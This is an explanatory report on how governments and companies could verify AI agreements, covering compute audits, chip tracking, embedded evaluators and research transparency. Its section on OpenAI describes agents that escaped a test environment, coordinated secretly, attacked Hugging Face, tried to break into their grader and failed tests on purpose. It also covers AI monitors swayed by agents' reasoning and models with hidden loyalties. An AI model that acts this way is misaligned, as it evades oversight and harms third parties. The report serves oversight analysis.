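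However, two honest runs of the same work can give slightly different results. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. A tiny change may occasionally lead the model to choose a different word. Inspectors who reject every mismatch will accuse honest operators, but tolerating small mismatches leaves some room for hidden messages in the model's answers.

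Cankaya and colleagues estimate that an operator could hide about 0.1 bits of data in each token. In the worst case, an operator who controlled all the answers from 200,000 chips working at full capacity could send out about 40 megabits of hidden data a second, enough to extract a one-terabyte model in less than three days. They consider this by far the largest remaining gap in their design.

The gap could be much smaller if AI computations became exactly repeatable. Many systems already give identical results when the hardware, software and grouping of requests are the same. DeepSeek has released software that makes this possible in a large commercial model, supposedly with little loss of speed. The operator would have to record these conditions, and the inspectors would need the same hardware or an exact simulation of it.

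### How many checks are enough

Repeating all the work would take a second data centre as large as the first, so inspectors would check a random sample. Suppose that they divide the record into equal segments and that 1% of the segments are illicit. One random check misses the illicit work with probability 0.99. The formula for the chance of at least one breakout works here too, so the probability that 300 checks catch at least one illicit segment is

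1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

This holds whether the record contains a million segments or a billion. What matters is the share of them that is illicit:

| Illicit share of the record | Random checks | Chance of catching at least one illicit segment |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 95% |
| 0.1% | 300 | 26% |
| 0.1% | 3,200 | 96% |
| 0.03% | 10,000 | 95% |

In a very large data centre with 100,000 H100s, 1% of the yearly capacity equals 1,000 chips working all year. By Scher and colleagues' figures, those chips could perform about 3 × 10²⁵ operations, about 30 times the MIRI draft's limit for a single training run. A run exactly at the limit would use only about 0.03% of the site's yearly capacity, so inspectors would need around 10,000 checks.

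Running 10,000 checks is still feasible. If each check repeated one hour of one chip's work, they would take little more than a year of a single chip's time. They would be difficult in practice because chips exchange data constantly while they train a model. To repeat one chip's hour, inspectors would also need a record of what the other chips sent it. A gateway at the edge of the cluster does not provide that record.

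The calculation also assumes that inspectors recognise illicit work whenever they check it. If they recognise it only half the time, 300 checks give them a 78% chance of catching a 1% violation, and they need 600 checks to get back to 95%. Inspectors may also raise false alarms. If one honest segment in 1,000 fails to match, 300 checks have a 26% chance of producing at least one mismatch even if nobody has cheated. Governments would need to agree in advance how many mismatches justify a closer look.

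Most importantly, the record has to be complete, because checking it cannot reveal illicit work that the operator left out. Cankaya and colleagues suggest that inspectors could become confident that the record is complete by confirming so much declared work that the chips would have had no time for anything else. This argument is strong for a busy site, but if the operator says the chips were idle half the time, inspectors would need other evidence of that, such as power readings.

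The checks must also happen quickly enough to be useful. Inspectors who spread 300 checks over a year would do 25 a month. If an operator used 1% of its capacity illicitly for one month, that month's checks would have only a 22% chance of catching it. To detect a breakout that takes three months, inspectors might need to do 300 checks every few weeks.

### Reporting a verdict without revealing the model

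A company will not want to send its most valuable model to a facility that its rival controls. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that both sides build, maintain and guard together, and whose contents neither can read.

The operator sends its code, model and data to the testing centre in encrypted form. The centre first checks that they match the hashes recorded earlier, so the operator can't substitute an innocent model for the one it used. It then runs the agreed tests and releases only the results. The operator might allow it to release only a pass or a fail, because a longer report could reveal more secrets.

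Both sides can inspect the tests beforehand to make sure the tests don't copy anything they shouldn't. But an operator that knows a test in detail may be able to train its model to pass, so inspectors will want to keep some tests secret. The operator then needs evidence that a test it can't see does only what the inspectors claim. Harack and colleagues call for research on how to provide such evidence, though they doubt it can ever be perfect.

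Operators may also ask for a delay between the work and the check, so that anything that leaks is already out of date. Harack and colleagues treat the length of this delay as something to negotiate. A longer delay would leave rivals less time to stop a breakout.

### How soon these checks could be ready, and what they would cost

Harack and colleagues judged which kinds of AI agreement governments could verify in 2025 and which they could verify after five years of serious effort.

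| Type of agreement | Verifiable in 2025 | After five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|
| Pool AI resources for an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Share AI chips | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | Yes, on the same condition |
| Detect and respond to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computation in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

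The change from "no" to "yes" for data centres is the most important judgement for a balance of power. It rests on fairly cautious assumptions, including rapid improvement in algorithms and the use of AI by armies and intelligence agencies that want to keep their work secret, but it is still a forecast about systems nobody has built. Harack and colleagues think engineers might design, build and install equipment outside the AI chips after as little as several months of focused work. They also say many questions remain about the difficulty, cost and time of deploying the network-based scheme widely. Both judgements could be right if the devices are fairly easy to make and most of the work is in securing thousands of them. Harack and colleagues suggest running the chip-based and network-based schemes side by side, so that a flaw in one would not defeat both.

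*Introducing Plan A* gives a shorter timetable, putting the monitoring technology for whitesites one to two years away. Its author had recently recommended grants to organisations developing the technology, and so has some knowledge of the field but perhaps also a reason to be optimistic.

According to 80,000 Hours, the first monitoring hardware for Plan A would cost less than $10 billion in total, and the equipment might then add 0.1% to 1% to the price of each new data centre, or $10 million to $100 million for one that costs $10 billion. As a rough comparison, the €22.5 million that Cankaya and colleagues estimate for hard drives alone would be close to 1% of the price of 100,000 H100s, which would cost about $3 billion at the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues give. Their storage estimate assumes very wasteful storage, so the range for Plan A looks plausible. That range covers only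 hardware, not inspectors' salaries or losses from any leaked secrets.

Money is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle, but time could be. The MIRI draft would bring chips into declared sites within 120 days, while secure monitoring built into chips may be two to five years away. Until then, governments would have to let foreign inspectors work beside their most valuable computers or switch those computers off.

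## Finding hidden chips and secret projects

A government could pass every inspection at its declared data centres while training a dangerous model somewhere else. To rule out a secret project, rivals also need to know that the government has declared nearly all of its data centres.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the control of AI chips into three tasks for governments: stopping monitored sites from breaking the rules, bringing every new chip into a monitored site, and finding the existing chips that remain hidden. (A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the kind of chip that runs most AI.) The eight proposals it compares focus more on monitored sites than on new or hidden chips. As the computing power needed for a violation falls, Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to be the first of the three tasks to fail, because smaller sites leave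 fewer traces.

### Sales and factory records

New chips are easier to track than existing ones, because so few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost all advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could follow every new chip from the factory to a monitored data centre. If that failed, governments could halt production. Once no new chips were going untracked, governments would only have to search for those already in circulation.

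Records of past sales are less complete. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the AI industry, estimates the number of chips from sellers' revenue, typical prices and company disclosures. It divides them among the main owners and groups the rest under "Other", which it has not fully broken down. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips (about 78%) to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace much of this remainder too, leaving roughly a million chips unaccounted for.

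It is possible to know who owns chips without knowing where they are. Epoch's catalogue of data centres covers only 15% of the chips. It is limited to large sites that researchers could confirm from public sources, so a determined search would find more.

Sales records also miss what happens after the first sale. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that, despite American export controls, smugglers brought chips with the computing power of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s into China through 2025. The median estimate, equivalent to 660,000 H100s, would be about a third of all China's computing power. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000, and the rest is an estimate of undetected smuggling.

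Investigators can be unaware of large projects even when reporters can find the plans. Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* describes plans that Bloomberg reported, including projects in Xinjiang. People familiar with American government investigations told Bloomberg they had not known of the Xinjiang projects, and they doubted that any smuggling network could supply so many chips. They may have been right to doubt this, since the plans did not specify a source for the chips.

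### Satellites, heat and electricity

Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so a large data centre needs a lot of cooling equipment, which satellites can photograph without the owner's permission. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably find sites above about 10 megawatts, enough to run 10,000 H100s. The chips would fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, but large cooling towers are rare on buildings that small. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones.

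| Size of site | Power | Cooling | What else looks like it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Very few buildings of the same size |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and offices |
| 100 | 100 kilowatts | Ordinary outdoor air-conditioning units | Much of any city, since the whole site fits in a 12-metre container |

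The 10-megawatt limit comes mainly from one test, in which a classifier built by the researcher Joshua Clymer identified every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that one open study cannot establish how small a site can be detected, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better. Aircraft and drones can take sharper pictures, but they show only the outside of a building, and a government can close its airspace to them.

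Whether a detection limit of 10,000 H100s is good enough depends on what an agreement forbids. The MIRI draft agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, which 16 H100s would take two years to complete. At the same efficiency, 10,000 H100s would need just over a day, and the 100 in a shipping container would need about four months. Satellites alone therefore couldn't enforce that ban. Two of the other proposals set the cap at 10²⁷ FLOP, which 10,000 H100s would take more than three years to reach.

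Electricity records can also help find hidden data centres, which draw power steadily day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. An electricity company can easily notice a steady draw of 10 megawatts, but smelters, chip factories and cryptocurrency miners also use power this way. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency sites in the US alone, with capacities of up to 500 megawatts. The number of sites to check also rises quickly as the size threshold falls. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide are above 10 megawatts and 10,000 to 30,000 are above 100 kilowatts.

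Electricity companies would have to hand over these records, and a government with a secret project could forbid them to do so or generate the project's power off the grid. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think a site at the top of that range would be hard to hide.

### Signals, spies and whistleblowers

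Intercepted communications are of limited help because the heavy traffic between chips during training stays inside the site, and the operator can disconnect the cluster from the outside world. Sensors that pick up vibration, noise or electromagnetic emissions may help confirm that an underground site exists, but someone has to place them nearby, so they are of little use for searching a whole country.

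People may be harder to hide than machines. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) contains up to a hundred measures, by Koopmanschap and Barten's count. They include interviews, human spies, protection for whistleblowers and tracking where AI researchers work. Such tracking could show that a group of specialists had left their usual employers without an obvious new job, but it would also mean monitoring many people who had done nothing wrong.

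Suppose that each person who knows about a secret project has a 0.1% chance of revealing it in a given year, and that these chances are independent. The chance that someone reveals it then rises with the number of people who know and the number of years it must stay secret.

| People who know | Chance of a leak in one year | Chance over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5% | 39% |
| 500 | 39% | 99% |

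The 0.1% figure is only illustrative. A state that jails whistleblowers and watches their families could lower everyone's chance of leaking at once, and rewards or safe passage abroad could raise it. A leak is also useful only if foreign governments believe it, and a single witness may be mistaken or lying.

### Inspections on demand

In a challenge inspection, one party names a site it suspects, and the other must let inspectors in at short notice. Six of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include such inspections, among them the MIRI draft.

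Inspectors who get inside a building can settle questions that satellite photographs leave open. But they need to know where to go, so inspections work best as the last stage of a search. The notice period also matters, because a lorry could take a container away in an hour, though nobody could clear out a 10,000-chip site and its cooling towers overnight. Refusing to admit inspectors would be evidence that a government is hiding something, but governments also have legitimate reasons to keep foreigners out of military buildings.

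### How weak clues add up

Weak clues can narrow a search considerably when used together. Suppose a country has 10,000 buildings of the right size, which is too many for inspectors to visit. Of these, 1 in 20 has unusually heavy cooling, and 1 in 20 has an unexplained steady electrical load. If the two features occur independently in ordinary buildings, only about 25 will have both, which is few enough to visit.

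The same holds for the chance of catching a project. If four methods each have a 30% chance of finding it, and they succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.7⁴ ≈ 76%.

The methods are unlikely to be independent, however, because a government that works to defeat one will probably try to defeat the others. Suppose instead that half of all secret projects are careless and half are careful, and that each method catches 55% of the careless ones and 5% of the careful ones. Each method still catches 30% on average. Together, the four would catch 96% of the careless projects but only 19% of the careful ones, which are the kind a well-resourced state is most likely to run. The overall rate would be about 57%.

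Governments should prefer a mix of detection methods that won't all fail against the same precautions. Satellites and power records become less useful if a project is underground with its own generators, while factory records and reports from engineers don't depend on where the chips end up.

### Plan A's missing 1.5%

Plan A estimates that governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips by combining these methods. *Introducing Plan A* explains that most of the chips are in giant data centres that use as much electricity as whole power plants produce, and that customer records would lead governments to the rest.

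If a careful search of public sources would leave roughly a million of today's 20.2 million chips unaccounted for, outside researchers would miss about 5%. Plan A assumes governments would miss less than a third of that share. They could plausibly find many of the chips that outside researchers miss, because they have powers such as demanding company records. Smuggling makes this harder. If a third of China's computing power arrived illegally, governments would have to find more than 95% of the smuggled chips to leave only 1.5% of China's computing power hidden, even if they found all the other chips. Many smuggled chips may be in large, visible data centres, but nobody knows how many.

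In Plan A's scenario, the world has the equivalent of about 200 million H100s at the start of 2029, so 1.5% would be 3 million. But the estimate applies to each country separately. The AI Futures Project assumes that a secret Chinese project would have about 500,000, which would be 1.5% of a Chinese stock of about 33 million.

Today, 1.5% of the world's stock would be about 300,000 chips. The Information, a technology news site, reported plans for 1.2 gigawatts of power at OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, enough for about 1.2 million H100s at a kilowatt each. A secret project with 300,000 chips would have about a quarter as many, and one with the scenario's 500,000 would have about 40% as many. Newer chips do more work per watt, so the campus's advantage could be larger than this.

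A hidden stock of 300,000 chips would be dangerous because, if they could all work together, they could reach the MIRI draft's limit for a training run in about an hour. They would need about 300 megawatts of power, so they would have to be either kept at one site, much larger than the smallest that satellites can find, or spread over dozens of smaller sites. Spreading them out would make each site harder to notice, but more people would have to keep the secret.

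### Why a secret project might fall behind

The AI Futures Project calculates that a project using the hidden 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach superintelligence and gain a decisive advantage. Without an agreement, the scenario has superintelligence arriving in about 2031, only a year after the pause would have taken full effect. A baffled reader on LessWrong asked why a secret project would need ten years to do one year's work, especially when Plan A requires companies to publish their research.

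The reply was that the project would have too few chips. About half of the world's 200 million H100-equivalents would be doing AI research, 200 times as many as the secret project would have. If progress depended only on chips, the project would need 200 years to match one year of that research. Published algorithms would shorten this by letting the project do more with the same chips.

A rough calculation shows how much depends on those algorithms. Suppose that better algorithms make each chip *g* times as productive every year, and that the secret project receives every improvement at once. It will finish the year's work after *T* years, where

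(*g*ᵀ − 1) ÷ ln *g* = 200.

| Improvement in algorithms | Time the secret project needs |
|---|---|
| None | 200 years |
| 1.5 times a year | 11 years |
| 3 times every two years | 9 years |
| 3 times a year | 5 years |

The last row is close to the recent rate of improvement that Cunningham and colleagues used. This calculation isn't the AI Futures Project's own model, and it leaves out the help that a secret project's AIs would give its researchers, which would shorten the times. It also leaves out that some improvements work only on very large clusters, which would lengthen them. One commenter estimated that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale. Even so, the calculation suggests that a decade is a reasonable estimate only if governments slow algorithmic progress considerably.

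The AI Futures Project accepts that leaks matter and says this is a main reason Plan A would improve AI mostly by adding chips. It expects companies to spend less on finding new algorithms if they have to publish them. Several readers doubted that this would be enough, because the first company to use a discovery would still benefit and researchers like to publish. According to one reader, an author of the plan agreed on a podcast that most of the slowdown in algorithmic progress would have to come from regulation. Another critic thought regulators could slow that progress by no more than half, because companies would copy a useful trick long before officials agreed that it was dangerous. The nine-year row in the table shows the case where algorithms improve at half the recent rate.

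One reader instead proposed keeping advanced methods secret, penalizing researchers who spread them, and stationing American and Chinese officials in each other's laboratories. This could keep dangerous methods from small groups, but another commenter pointed out that both governments, the two parties best able to run a large secret project, would still learn them.

### Home-made chips and long pauses

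A secret project could grow if its government also made chips in secret. For now this would be difficult even for China. IFP, an American think tank, put China's production of AI chips at 1–4% of American production in 2025 and 1–2% in 2026, and expected Huawei not to match Nvidia's H200, an improved version of the H100, until late 2027 at the earliest. Plan A's factory auditors would cover Chinese plants too. Koopmanschap and Barten think that a hidden factory couldn't make frontier chips today, and that any future one would be easier to find than the data centre it supplied.

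If the hidden stock cannot grow, its share of the world total will shrink as other countries build more. Epoch AI finds that total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. At that rate, a stock that starts at 1.5% of the total would fall below 0.5% after one year and to about 0.14% after two. Hidden chips may also wear out. One commenter believed that most last about five years, which would make a ten-year project very hard without new supplies.

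A shrinking share makes the secret project weaker relative to everyone else, but it doesn't slow the project down. If the legal developers stop at a given capability level, the project can keep going and eventually pass them. *Introducing Plan A* therefore treats hidden chips as one reason not to prolong the agreement. Another is that treaties tend to collapse. The START agreements on nuclear weapons lasted a few decades, and the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years.

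Some readers wanted to go further and dismantle the factories that make AI chips, so that nobody could race quickly even if the agreement failed. The AI Futures Project thought this might be as good as Plan A or better, but worried about hidden chips. A secret project with 100,000 GPUs would matter little in a world full of data centres, but if everyone else had given up their chips, it might by 2040 be only a few years from fully automating AI research, and superintelligence would probably follow within a few more years. The reader who had proposed the idea was less worried, and thought that spies had an over 70% chance of finding such a project and that other states would then bomb it.

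The AI Futures Project is confident that by 2040 governments would know whether a secret project existed, thanks to reliable lie detectors and better ways to verify what AI systems are doing. It is less sure what would happen without these inventions, but thinks governments would still very likely detect a project of 500,000 H100-equivalents. *Additional research for Plan A*, which the group published the day after the plan, says it still has "tons of uncertainty" about the best strategies and invites other researchers to test whether the plan is feasible.

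## Watching research inside rival companies

Governments that found every hidden chip could still miss a breakout at a company that had declared all of its chips. Counting chips shows how much computing a company can do, but not how efficiently its algorithms use the chips. If algorithms improve threefold each year, the rate Cunningham and colleagues used, a company with a year's worth of secret discoveries could keep up with a rival that had three times as many chips.

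Counting a company's chips also doesn't show rivals what its unreleased models can do, or how much those models are speeding up its research. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion column in The New Indian Express, compares this with the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The treaty left out underground tests because other countries couldn't detect them from a distance. According to the column, a data centre training its own successor looks exactly the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes. Monitoring equipment inside the site might reveal the training run, but dangerous research by a finished model would be harder to spot.

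A secret loyalty is a disposition that someone trains into a model so that it serves them while appearing to serve its users. An army might use such a model for years without trouble, until the model's maker wanted to stage a coup. Training such a model would take about as many chips and as much electricity as training an honest one.

Finding any of this requires looking at the research itself. A company could admit outsiders its rivals trust, let the rivals inspect the research directly, or publish nearly all of it.

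### Embedded evaluators

The best-known proposal for admitting outsiders comes from *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He argues that companies should slow the growth of AI capabilities, which he calls pacing, so that safety work can keep up. His reasons are that AI has been speeding up AI research since about the summer of 2026, and that in July a large group of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) attacked another company without being told to.

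Amodei's plan begins with embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with ongoing access similar to an employee's. They would check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine both its training process and its finished models. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei considers evaluators the key to verifying any promise to slow down, since a company's rivals would otherwise have to take its word.

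Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Bank supervisors work for a government that can order the bank to change, but the evaluators he describes work for private organisations and enter a company only with its consent. If they find something alarming, their main power is to tell the public.

Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for other companies. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators with employee-like access. Elon Musk endorsed the call for pacing but thought research itself was unlikely to slow, and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. If they do, companies will have more capabilities that their rivals can't see, and evaluators will matter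 more.

### What outsiders learned at OpenAI

The July attack shows how much an outside investigation can add. OpenAI was testing its agents on cybersecurity problems, some of which were impossible to solve. About 1,200 agents, most of them running an unreleased research model, escaped their closed test environment, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised board, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI. They also tried to break into the system grading them.

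OpenAI disclosed the attack in July and let in three investigators, two from METR and a contractor from Redwood Research, another safety non-profit. They spent six days on site, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026). METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on 26 August, was the first detailed public account of how the agents had worked together. The agents had divided up tasks and tried to keep their plans secret, and some had accepted failure on their own tests to help the group. An inspector who only counted chips would not have noticed anything wrong, because OpenAI had ordered the tests the chips were running.

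But OpenAI decided how much the investigators could examine. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that the agents had been breaking into systems for two months, but OpenAI restricted the investigation to the week of the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's own report covered the two months in less depth.

The investigators also had far more material than they could read. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack, according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026). They saw no sign that it had lied to them but weren't confident that they would have noticed. Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, told reporters that the AI analysis was very credulous and that the rogue agents' reasoning often swayed it. Giving evaluators more access won't solve this problem, because it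 also gives them more to read.

METR and Redwood also ran a pilot review of the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents, and found several weaknesses that OpenAI says it has since fixed. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose anything it removed, so rivals would have had to judge OpenAI's safety from what it chose to leave in.

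### The evaluators in place by December 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI have since let in more outsiders, on very different terms. In October, CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that six METR employees had company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. The blogger thezvi describes these agreements in detail in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

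| Company | Evaluator | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
| Anthropic | SecureBio | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in a company risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval to publish |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Lasts four months. OpenAI may redact confidential evidence |
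| OpenAI | METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | Covers only that run, though a second assessment is under discussion |
| OpenAI | Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests of how models behave | Lasts six weeks. Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

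METR's position at Anthropic is the closest to what Amodei described. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. It can require narrow redactions, but METR may publicly dispute them as long as it doesn't reveal what was redacted. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, Anthropic also encourages its staff to talk to METR as they would to colleagues who work on AI risks.

However, METR can't see the architecture, or basic design, of Anthropic's models. A company has good commercial reasons to keep this secret, but it is also a likely place for a discovery that could upset a balance of power. METR might notice the effects of such a discovery, like an unexpected jump in test scores, without learning the cause.

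OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. Thezvi thinks OpenAI chose good evaluators but points out that none will check whether the company follows its own safety practices, the main purpose of Amodei's proposal. The evaluators have no access to the company's internal chat, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

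Employees may also be afraid to talk to evaluators. OpenAI fired three employees in October for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe the real reason was their communication with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whoever is right, worried employees are less likely to mention problems to evaluators, and evaluators with limited access depend on employees to tell them where to look.

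By December, thezvi had concluded in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the promise of employee-like access had not fully survived, because companies in general, even well-meaning ones, have intellectual property to hide. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) now proposes legislation that would include embedded evaluators and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

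### Whether rivals would believe the evaluators

A company's rivals learn only what its evaluators publish, but that can be valuable. METR's November study showed every other developer that Anthropic was speeding up, even with Anthropic's redactions. If METR had not published the finding, Anthropic might have become safer, but its rivals would have been no better at judging its lead.

An evaluator that works at several companies can compare them, but it could also pass secrets between them, even by accident, which is one reason companies restrict access. Planned Obsolescence, a blog whose author works at METR, describes an early exercise in which, as a precaution, a single METR employee had to hide his reactions in meetings with his own manager for three weeks to avoid revealing how the work was going (Planned Obsolescence).

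Evaluators also need to be independent of the companies they assess. Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, and the two already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. Critics have also questioned METR's independence. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* acknowledges that METR claims to take no money from AI companies, but says that it gets some funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. None of this shows that METR's findings are wrong, but a competitor that already distrusts Anthropic might prefer an evaluator it had helped to choose.

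Even an independent evaluator may have too few staff. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, argues that six people cannot audit a leading AI company because they would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents and still leave some unread. This is a serious problem for detecting a breakout, since a company could hide one where the evaluators were least likely to look. Six people may still be enough to detect a doubling in the pace of research, which would affect much of the company's work.

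### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord that extends outside auditing to more of the industry. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its main elements as internal controls, audits and board oversight. Each company is to monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, and hire an external auditor or evaluator to check it again. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and is responsible for getting problems fixed.

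Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord creates no common auditor and prescribes no testing method, though the companies will meet regularly to set standards. Two companies could therefore pass audits of very different quality. The auditors will also judge whether a company's safeguards work, not how far ahead the company is. A developer with excellent safeguards could pass its audit a month before it gained a decisive advantage, and its rivals might learn nothing from the result.

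### Letting rivals check each other

Competitors have the expertise to understand one another's research and a strong motive to find cheating. They could exchange staff or agree to test each other's models. More ambitiously, each company could let its rivals' AI systems monitor its most critical activity, such as its largest training runs and the work of its AI researchers. AI monitors could read far more than a small team of people can, and a monitor from another company would be less likely to share a secret loyalty with the models it was watching.

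Monitoring is difficult because it can expose both companies' secrets. An AI monitor can't judge a training run without reading the code, which may contain the company's best ideas, and the monitor's makers could train it to pass those ideas on. The company being monitored might also copy the monitor, a valuable model running on a rival's premises. Both sides would probably need something like the jointly guarded data centre that Harack and colleagues propose for testing models.

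They could also limit what the monitor reports. If it can send only "alarm" or "no alarm" once a day, it can leak at most one bit a day, or 365 bits a year, which is about 45 characters of ordinary computer text. But an alarm alone doesn't show what is wrong, so someone has to investigate, and the investigation may expose the secrets the system was supposed to protect. False alarms would make such investigations common, and a credulous monitor, like the AI METR used, might miss real problems.

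### Competition law

American competition law makes it risky for rivals to do much of this monitoring together. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, including plain agreements to limit output, as illegal whatever their effects. They judge others by weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

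A joint promise to slow AI development could count as an agreement to limit output under antitrust law. If a court saw it that way, the law firm Holland & Knight thinks a safety argument would be unlikely to succeed as a defense. Companies would face less legal risk if they invested together in safety research and each set its own timetable, though an existing law on cooperative research protects them only partially. Embedded evaluators avoid the problem because a company can admit them without agreeing on anything with its competitors.

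The problem returns when companies have to act on what the evaluators find. *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal, includes a scheme in which a single auditor tests several developers' models, and every developer pauses if any model fails. The developers would not have to show their models to one another, but they would still be competitors agreeing to stop work. Miller (2026) reports in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that Amodei has asked for a waiver that would let companies discuss joint limits.

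The American Conservative objects that pacing would create a cartel, because established companies could afford to comply with the new rules and start-ups could not. This objection is stronger against joint limits on progress, which could protect the leaders from competition, than against evaluators. If governments set the limits, companies would not need to agree among themselves, though the largest might still have too much influence over the rules.

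### Total Research Transparency

Plan A would go much further and make companies publish their research, a policy the AI Futures Project calls Total Research Transparency. Planned Obsolescence says that, to a first approximation, everyone could see anything that any AI researcher can see, and anyone could run any experiment that any AI researcher can run. The public would be able to read training code, model designs, and graphs of how performance improves with more computing power. Outsiders could also give a model further training to see how it changes.

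Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, would stay secret. Even the companies' own researchers couldn't see them directly, so an employee couldn't simply copy a model and sell it. Customer data and a small amount of other sensitive information would also stay secret.

In May 2026, METR published its Frontier Risk Report on AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, the companies shared their most capable internal models and a good deal of private information with METR, and the report documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

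METR had to send its questions in advance and justify each one. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the companies' answers, and for months only a few people at METR could see and discuss all the information. A friend of the Planned Obsolescence author compared the process to auditing a building's security without blueprints, by asking the owners whether they knew of any unlocked doors.

With open research, outsiders wouldn't have to guess in advance what would matter. Thousands of people could read the records, including researchers at competing companies, who would understand them best and have the most reason to complain. Regulators could also enforce vaguer rules. For example, many companies say they want to avoid putting too much training pressure on a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, because the model might learn to hide its reasoning. An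 inspector would need an exact definition of "too much", but if the records were open, other researchers could see what a company had done and dispute it immediately.

Secret loyalties would be harder to train into a model if everyone could read the company's records of how it trained the model. Because the weights are closed, readers would still need proof that an army was using the model described in those records. Hashes and repeated computations, which inspectors might also use in data centres, could help provide that proof.

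### The case against opening everything

Open research would also help covert projects. In a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a Chinese company gets promising results in 2031 with AI that keeps learning while it works. Researchers around the world quickly notice and begin to argue about whether the method is safe. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that the breakthrough would be a "huge gift" to any covert project. The American and Chinese governments eventually ban the method, but a covert project could keep using the published research.

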